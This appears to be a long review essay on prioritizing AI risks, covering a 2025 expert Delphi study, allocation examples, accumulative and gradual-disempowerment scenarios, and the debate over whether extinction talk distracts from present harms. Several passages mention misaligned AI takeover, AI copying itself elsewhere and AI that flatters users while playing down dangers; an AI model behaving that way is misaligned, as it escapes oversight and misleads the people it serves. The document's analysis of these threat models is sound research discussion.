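Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is. Several of them then joined a larger group that asked experts to judge this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this Delphi study, a method in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

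The experts considered the Repository's 24 subdomains over the five years to 2030. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in financial loss, or comparable harm that is harder to measure, such as a global collapse of democracy.

The experts made these estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In the first scenario, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table below gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

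| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

The average severities are so close that the order of the five means very little. AI misalignment, the item nearest to loss of control, started at about 17 per cent and fell to 9 per cent with mitigations. On these figures, it is one of several serious dangers of about the same size.

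With pragmatic mitigations, every risk became less severe, but none fell below a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. This uneven result seems to support the claim that different risks need different remedies, though the largest falls were among risks that started high and had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues could not separate this effect from a belief that some risks are easier to reduce.

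Their discussion of remedies partly supports both views. They argue that safeguards built into a model cannot solve problems caused by market structure and the distribution of wealth, and that these problems call for competition policy and protection for workers. They also point out that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard in that model might reduce all three risks.

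The experts expected the dangers to differ by sector, with finance especially exposed to fraud, health care to discrimination and loss of privacy, and national security to weapons and cyberattacks. But they rated AI users and the wider public as highly vulnerable to nearly all the risks, which weakens the claim that each danger has its own victims. They assigned most of the responsibility for nearly every risk to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

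Saeri and colleagues also let every expert choose, from the whole list, the three risks that worried them most. No single danger dominated. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have chosen each risk, so only about twice that share chose the leading risk.

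### Reading the 18 in 24

These results are easy to exaggerate because a loss of US$100 billion, about $12 for each person alive, is enough to reach the top level and is far less severe than the end of civilization. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after testers noted that some risks already cost more than that in a year. An expert who expects a costly wave of AI-assisted crime and an expert who expects human extinction would both put points in the top level. The study therefore cannot test the main claim of the single-danger framing, that loss of control would be far worse than the other catastrophes because it would be permanent.

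The threshold also explains part of the gap between these figures and other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments whose participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths.

The experts' backgrounds may have raised the numbers further. Many people who agree to answer a long survey about AI risk are already worried about it. Each expert also rated severity only in fields they said they knew, where they may be even more worried. Some of those groups were small, and only 34 experts said they knew about environmental harm. The averages are also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 25 per cent for power centralization.

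If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because they did not ask about the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. A race between AI companies, for example, might make several of these catastrophes more likely together.

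The categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems are able to do, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in both, so one imagined epidemic can raise two of the 18 figures. Conversely, if someone split a danger with an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe into two separate dangers with 9 per cent each, neither would be counted.

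Splitting a danger into separate options also lowers the share of people who choose each one. In the question about top concerns, 22.1 per cent of the experts chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6 per cent chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. If a single option called "damage to public debate" had replaced these two, and everyone who chose either had chosen it, its share would have been between 22.1 and 43.7 per cent, depending on how many experts had picked both. At 43.7 per cent, it would have ranked first by a wide margin.

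Fears about loss of control could fall under several items on the same list, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency and risks from many interacting systems. An expert who worried about little else could have used all three choices on them. The 26.8 per cent figure shows that the experts did not agree on any one item in this list, but they might have agreed on one in a shorter list.

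### Where four units of effort should go

A hypothetical example shows what the two sides must disagree about. Suppose there are only two risks, with expected losses (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) of 10 and 5. A government has four units of effort, and each unit halves the remaining expected loss from the risk it is applied to.

If all four units go to the larger risk, each one halves its expected loss, which falls from 10 to 0.625. The smaller risk stays at 5, so the total is 5.625. If the government moves one unit to the smaller risk, the larger ends at 1.25 and the smaller at 2.5, for a total of 3.75. Concentrating on the larger risk leaves people worse off because the first three units have already reduced it so much that the fourth removes only 0.625, when it could remove 2.5 from the smaller risk.

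Now suppose the larger expected loss is 100 instead of 10.

| Units on the larger and smaller risk | Total left if the losses are 10 and 5 | Total left if the losses are 100 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 5.625 | 11.25 |
| 3 and 1 | 3.75 | 15 |
| 2 and 2 | 3.75 | 26.25 |

The government now does best by putting all four units into the larger risk. After three units that risk is still 12.5, so the fourth removes 6.25, more than it would remove from the smaller risk. With four units and this halving rule, the government should concentrate on the larger risk whenever it is more than eight times the smaller one. Both sides can therefore agree that loss of control is the worst danger and still disagree about what to do, because the answer depends on how much worse it is. Someone who counts the loss of humanity's whole future will easily put the ratio above eight to one, unless loss of control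 is very unlikely or another danger, such as an engineered pandemic, threatens the same loss.

Even a much larger risk may not deserve priority if effort does little to reduce it. Suppose each unit of spending removes only 1 per cent of the larger risk but halves the smaller one. With losses of 100 and 5, the first unit would remove 1 from the larger risk or 2.5 from the smaller. A second unit spent on the smaller risk would remove another 1.25, so the government should spend its first two units there. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control advanced AI could therefore reasonably put more money into other problems for now, while someone who thinks a worldwide halt would work has a much stronger reason to concentrate on getting one.

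The example also assumes that each unit helps with only one risk. If each unit halved both losses, the government would not have to choose between them, and four units would reduce losses of 10 and 5 to less than 1 in total. Secure storage of AI models might help with two risks at once, because it makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and for a system to copy itself elsewhere. A law against discriminatory hiring software would probably help with only one. The case for treating the risks separately gets weaker as their remedies overlap more.

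A government cannot always move effort freely from one risk to another. Staff who investigate data leaks cannot simply start testing models for deception, so cutting the budget for privacy work might do little for control research.

### Can a list set priorities?

The usual objection to lists is that they treat every item alike. The Repository is open to this objection because its readers learn that AI might devalue human creativity and might help build weapons, but not which is worse.

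Saeri and colleagues cite advice from ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, to rank risks by likelihood and harm and then divide effort in proportion to expected harm. In the example with losses of 100 and 5, this rule would put about 3.8 of the four units into the larger risk. The multiple-risk framing therefore allows someone to put nearly all their effort into one danger, as long as they first compare it with the others.

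A list can also reveal neglected dangers. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a joint project with MIT in which researchers compared more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents with the Repository's categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the documents most often cover model safety, security, privacy and transparency. Power centralization is among the subdomains they cover least, although the Delphi experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. This may be partly because lawmakers have more legal and technical tools for the familiar subjects. If effort brings diminishing returns, as in the example, a little more effort could still help most on the neglected subjects.

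Even the Delphi study supplies only part of what a government would need. Saeri and colleagues asked how bad each risk is and who should deal with it, but not which measures would work or what they would cost. Their results could help a minister decide which risks to worry about, but not how to divide money among them. Someone who wants to spend all the money on preventing loss of control would also need an estimate of how much the spending would reduce that risk.

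## Views that join many risks into one path to catastrophe

Some researchers think ordinary harms such as fraud, propaganda and unemployment could combine into a catastrophe that none of them would cause alone. On this view, a government that divides its effort between risks is wrong to assume it can count each one separately, and nobody has to choose between one danger and several.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

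In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, one abrupt event, typically a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the second route to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

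Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, to illustrate the decisive view. Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", and says that an existential one must be the moment in history at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh objects that this overlooks catastrophes that build up from harms nobody would call existential.

Ord defines the catastrophe, while Kasirzadeh describes how it comes about, and a decisive moment can have slow causes. Her path to catastrophe ends in a sudden collapse, which Ord could call the decisive moment. Her objection is stronger against how people use such a definition, because anyone looking for one decisive event will tend to study the last step and ignore the years before it.

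Her main illustration is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. AI systems manipulate people with propaganda tailored to each person and adjusted to their reactions, until reasoned public debate is nearly impossible. At the same time, security worsens as criminals turn household devices into networks that can attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can no longer tell a friend's message from a fake. Democracies adopt the surveillance methods of dictatorships, and citizens censor themselves because they might be watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy.

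Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

A simple list of risks would include separate scores for the cyberattack, the propaganda and the unemployment. On the accumulative view, the same attack would do far more damage in a society already weakened by the other harms. Researchers could test part of this by comparing how quickly places with different levels of public trust recover from similar blackouts.

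The scenario is less convincing than the general idea. In Kasirzadeh's theory, a modest disturbance can bring down a fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents is large enough that it might be a catastrophe in a healthy society too. She also has to explain why the collapse would be permanent, since humanity has survived the fall of many civilizations. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as evidence. The pandemic did show how fast trouble spreads, but the world recovered from it. She gives no probabilities, leaves the critical thresholds for later work, and calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis.

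### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs neither the criminals nor the final shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. If AI can do the work instead, people lose the protection of being needed, without anyone deciding to remove it.

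In the economy, firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and later replace managers because they are slow. People who lose their wages also lose their buying power, so firms have less reason to make what those people want.

Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on. Ideas that made their followers unable to work or survive tended to die out. Once AI produces most of what people read and watch, and the economy no longer needs human labour, ideas that harm people can spread more easily.

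States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even selfish rulers have a reason to keep the population healthy and reasonably content. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI to run its police and offices would have less to fear from a strike or a revolt. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws.

These changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and for media that present it as progress. Voters and politicians then accept weaker rules, which speed up automation. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes how people who study one of these systems often expect another to fix the problem, for example by having the state regulate the economy. He grants that each answer is reasonable by itself. But all three systems are coming to rely less on people, so passing the problem along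 puts more strain on whichever system is left to keep people in power.

According to this argument, people could become richer and better served every year while having less and less influence, an outcome that a list of harms would miss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this loss permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. By that standard, a population that lives on state benefits but can still vote out its government has not permanently lost influence.

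*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay by a self-described newcomer to the field, questions the assumption that institutions now serve most people. It cites a study of 1,779 American policy issues which found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites. If institutions already serve a minority, part of the disempowerment began before AI.

### Would everyone lose power?

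In rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would, unless the AI were misaligned. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, humans can tax them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson therefore expects extreme concentration of power rather than universal disempowerment. He guesses that universal disempowerment from aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

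In an interview, Rob Wiblin raised the point about ownership with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud thought trying to set up such protections was a great idea. But ownership protects people only while a state enforces it, and someone who lives entirely on investments cannot go back to earning wages if they lose those investments.

Formal authority may not be enough either. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend it. This suggests that nominal rulers can end up with little real power, though English kings did not give theirs up peacefully. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II fled the country.

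Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling AI that does not seek power but does not fully serve its users. The companies profit from products that flatter people and play down long-term dangers. Customers adopt beliefs that justify using these products, and cautious people, who use less AI, own a shrinking share of the economy. This version depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for years, which Davidson doubts would happen because millions of AI systems would be working on the problem.

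### One cause behind many harms

Harms can also be connected by a common cause, even if they don't make one another worse. A company racing its rivals may cut testing short, release a model that helps criminals, and hand its research to AI that it does not fully understand. Concentrated power could also be a common cause, because a company too powerful to regulate can ignore complaints about privacy, jobs and safety. Grey and Segerie therefore discuss races and failures of collective action separately from the risks themselves, whereas the Delphi study rated competition as one of 24 risks.

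Kulveit and colleagues also rely on competition, since a firm or country that keeps slow humans in charge may fall behind one that does not. They discuss the "production web", a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies trade mostly with one another, faster than people can follow, and use up resources that people need, though no one in particular is to blame.

A list of harms and their probabilities does not show whether the harms share a cause. Suppose each of five harms has a 20 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others. Now suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance of a race between developers, and that each harm has a 36 per cent chance if the race happens and a 4 per cent chance if it does not. Each harm still has a 20 per cent chance overall, so the list is the same in both cases.

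| Harms that happen | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 46% |
| One or two | 61% | 41% |
| Three or more | 6% | 13% |

With a shared cause, people are more likely to escape all five harms, but also more likely to face several at once. A society that could cope with two harms but not three would be roughly twice as likely to collapse, even though each harm is no more likely than before. In this example, preventing the race would also cut the chance of each harm from 20 per cent to 4.

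Some real harms have causes other than a race. Remedies for competition can also conflict with remedies for concentrated power. For example, merging rival laboratories into one project would end the race between them but leave a single group in charge.

### What the gradual scenarios leave out

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. neglect the fact that slow scenarios give people years to object. He complains that feedback in their scenarios only ever makes matters worse, and that they treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers.

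Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that he thinks are missing. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its effects, just as a false rumour can cause a bank run. Shared beliefs can turn into organized movements, and he imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, in conflict with people who have lost theirs. Some early choices are hard to reverse, as when a British law of 1846 settled a dispute over railway gauges. The United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions that AI is unlikely to affect them at the same speed or in the same way. People may become attached to AI companions, or resent AI that limits their freedom, and these reactions pull politics in opposite directions.

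He proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause by expecting very advanced AI. It could happen before such AI exists. Their reaction could slow the technology or prevent it, so a forecast of superintelligence might be self-defeating. Some evidence for this came in September 2026, when fear of future systems brought Sanders and Bannon to the same event and Amodei called for a slowdown.

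Jedlička's criticism of Kasirzadeh goes a little too far, because Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots and wars and allows for temporary recoveries. But in that scenario, resistance to surveillance leads governments to impose more of it, the unrest hastens the collapse, and nobody manages to change course. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues barely discuss revolt and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

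Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues appear to have published a reply. Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) had already proposed one mechanism that March. In this account, institutions come to see human deliberation as a harmful delay and give more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to judge those decisions, and eventually cannot contest them. This makes the process more concrete, but it is another loop that only makes things worse, so it does not answer Jedlička's main objection.

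A better reply is that resistance often fails. Jedlička himself says that early nineteenth-century machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. He cites the 2023 American screenwriters' strike as a sign of resistance to come. But a strike works only while employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end that need.

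### The same danger with a slower cause?

These views resemble the single-danger framing in one respect, because smaller harms matter in them mainly for what they add to one irreversible catastrophe. Kasirzadeh hopes to reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about social harms, but she accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. If a biased program wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person has suffered an injustice even if no catastrophe follows. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" more loosely, for harm that builds up through everyday use of AI without a final collapse, which is closer to the multiple-risk framing.

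Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is a useful way to look at misalignment and concentrated power, not an important danger of its own. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* treats it as an additional danger, because it could happen even if developers kept AI from seeking power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks things could go wrong faster in other ways, but that humanity would still face this problem if it survived those.

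The collapse that Kasirzadeh describes and the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe differ from the takeover that MIRI fears in cause, not just in speed. If developers learned to make every AI system do what its owner wants, a takeover would be much less likely. Kasirzadeh's collapse could still happen, because criminals and propagandists would have obedient tools. The loss of influence could still happen too, though Davidson would expect a few people to keep their power.

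Different causes suggest different policies. Kasirzadeh recommends combining two approaches. For a decisive catastrophe, she proposes central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation rules. For an accumulative one, she wants many regulators to watch their own sectors and share data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that when no single system or event is the cause, much of the work has to happen after AI is in use, by managing how it enters society and making sure people can meet their basic needs. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's argument to treat employment as an AI safety issue, because a decline in shared prosperity could destabilize a society.

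People also disagree about when to act. Davidson would postpone most work on gradual disempowerment, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. It adds that the idea still needs a formal definition, and that researchers have yet to find the point at which human influence becomes critically weak. Without that definition and threshold, a regulator could not easily tell whether an AI system that drafts a minister's laws is helping the minister or has taken over the job.

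## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Kasirzadeh hopes to reconcile people who fear extinction with people who worry about social harms. One obstacle is that many researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions say talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from present harms. People have made this distraction claim about the public, the press, funders and lawmakers, often all at once.

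### What the critics say

Timnit Gebru made an early version of the claim in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. She wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had gained alarming influence and was driving the research agenda in AI. The movement has done much to shape research on existential risk, so her complaint was about money and careers as well as media attention.

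The pause letter of March 2023 drew a fuller statement from Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way. They named exploited workers and stolen data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that describing AI as a powerful mind makes the machine look responsible for what its builders do.

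The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May, and the journal Nature responded in June with *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which made two main objections. If governments believe that AI will be all-powerful, the journal argued, they will race to develop it, which brings the companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the journal that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

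Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, made the same argument about regulators in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They wrote that AI executives, meanwhile, had met President Biden and made toothless voluntary commitments that hinted at an apocalypse.

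In its strongest form, the claim is that talk of extinction can draw attention from present harms even if everyone involved is sincere. Reporters, officials and donors can follow only a few subjects at a time, and they take cues from one another about which ones matter. A threat to everyone makes a better headline than one man's wrongful arrest. The companies behind some of the present harms can then appear to be protecting people from a future one, and rules for machines that don't exist yet cost them little today.

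### Four claims that need different evidence

The distraction claim combines several claims that could be true or false independently.

| Version of the claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms | Experiments in which some people read about extinction and others do not |
| Extinction takes up space in the news and on political agendas | Coverage and agendas over time, compared with what would otherwise have filled them |
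| Money and researchers move away from present harms | Grants, budgets and careers |
| Companies use the subject to escape regulation | Laws passed or dropped, and what companies lobbied for |

Even clear evidence that attention had moved from present harms to extinction would not settle whether talk of extinction was a distraction. The word implies that the new subject deserves less attention than the old one, which is why we wouldn't call a doctor distracted for leaving a sprained wrist to treat a heart attack. Whether extinction deserves less attention than present harms depends on how likely and how bad each danger is.

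The philosopher Huw Price (2024) centres his reply to Nature, *Big bang, low bar*, on the argument that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, roughly 1 in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. He doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to be anywhere near that sure.

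This is a good reason to take extinction seriously, but it does not show that doing so takes nothing away from other subjects. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and thinks this favours dealing with both kinds of risk together. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also wanted to discuss both. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy will still see any effort spent on it as wasted. Figures about headlines and grants can only show whether present harms lost attention or funding, so two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether to call talk of extinction a "distraction".

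### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence concerns individual opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

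In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect participants' answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The three studies had 19 outcomes, including support for a petition, but the test of the distraction claim uses three of them: capability, likelihood and impact. Capability meant how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Likelihood meant the chance of the harm within ten years, and impact meant how significant it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability in the first study. They then realized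 that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in the second study and about all three in the last.

The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the average rating. A dash means that the article gives no figure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
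| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and some would probably have looked true by chance. The headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If concern about extinction also crowded out other worries, the rows on immediate harm should show decreases. Six of the seven figures in those rows are increases, though only one is significant.

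The exception is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where participants who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This result was clearly significant before correction, but afterwards the P value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. It is the only experimental support for the distraction claim and should not be dismissed.

Study 3 did not replicate this result. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on impact, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as the earlier one unlikely. Study 3 was also bigger, and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated one chosen at random from each category. But Study 3 had no British participants, so the difference in results could also reflect different populations. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found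 no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. Hoes was also cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Participants in Study 3 also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They thought the two would have about the same impact, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction.

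These results come from people who read five short items and answered questions immediately afterwards. By 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments could measure only the effect of a little more of it, not the effect of the whole debate since 2023. Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers when rating them, and someone who scores two dangers at eight out of ten may still write to a legislator about only one.

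Editors have limited space and committees have limited time, so they do have to choose which risks to address. A review article, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accordingly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open how such talk affects agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social and environmental harms.

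Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, responded to the experiments by saying he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the worry about individuals from the worry about groups that lobby for policy, and thought events had borne out neither. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work since 2023, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

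### Searches, summits and laws

If talk of extinction had drawn attention from present harms, the effect should have appeared soon after the spring of 2023. An analysis from the end of that year examined Google searches going back to January 2022 and found that searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright" were all higher after the burst of extinction coverage than before it. But interest in all aspects of AI was rising, so this alone proves little.

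The same analysis therefore included an attempt to allow for general interest in AI. It estimated how other searches changed when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity normally varies. Searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations, and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for "algorithmic bias" showed no clear change, while those for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 and those for "copyright" by 0.3. The estimates are reliable only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. People also look up copyright for many reasons unconnected with AI.

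Several prominent critics also gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the coverage. That isn't quite evidence that present harms gained attention, because part of the critics' larger audience came for the argument over extinction. Someone who looked up Bender in June 2023, for example, may have wanted to know whether the talk of extinction was hype, and learned nothing about wrongful arrests.

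American policy still addressed present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive", although she said that same month that putting hypothetical harms first shifts resources and legislative attention. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. Introducing a bill takes little commitment, however, so these bills are better evidence that legislators had noticed the problems than that they were willing to act on them.

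The Bletchley Park summit is better evidence for the claim. Only one of its four discussions of risk dealt with AI's effects on society, such as bias and inequality. The British hosts said they did not mean to minimize those problems, but thought existing national and international bodies could handle them better. That division of labour may have been sensible, but it meant that heads of government spent most of their time on dangers the critics thought speculative.

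Later summits provide a rough test of whether talk of extinction kept present harms off the agenda. If it did, present harms should have received more attention once summits stopped discussing extinction, but the New Delhi declaration of 2026 mentioned neither discrimination nor loss of control.

Some legislators have adopted the distraction claim. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from the more immediate problems of cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The Lords did not list wage theft or biased policing, which Hanna and Bender had put near the top. The article complains that neither side of the debate gives enough thought to poorer countries, and mentions earlier disinformation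 campaigns in Kenya.

Talk of present harms can also draw attention from extinction. Australian ministers put privacy law and workplace safety on their 2026 list of "AI safety" priorities, and people who want money for testing the most capable models could call that a distraction.

### Where the money went

Organizations that work on present harms did not obviously lose funding in 2023, and several grants grew. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are two of their main supporters.

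| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over five years | $1.33 million over three years | $0.11 million to $0.44 million |
| Ford to DAIR | $1.00 million over three years | $1.10 million over two years | $0.33 million to $0.55 million |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over two years | $0.35 million over two years | $0.10 million to $0.18 million |

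Both Ford grants came in August 2023, after the extinction statement. In November, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms, but didn't say over what period. The record is mixed, since DAIR received $1 million from MacArthur in 2021 but no comparable grant in 2023.

These figures make a sudden collapse in funding implausible. They can't rule out a slower loss, because foundations often take months to decide on a grant and longer to change their priorities. They also don't show what the same groups would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. That talk might have drawn money away from them, or the general alarm about AI might have made donors more generous. The grants also come from foundations already committed to work on present harms. The critics' worry applies better to money that could fund work on either present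 harms or extinction, such as a university's budget for new posts or a government's research fund.

### Do the companies benefit?

Bender still accuses companies of profiting from exaggeration. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she says that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". According to Scroll.in, her 2025 book with Hanna argues that people who promise utopia and people who predict doom share an almost religious faith in what the technology can do, which would mean that warnings about extinction also advertise it.

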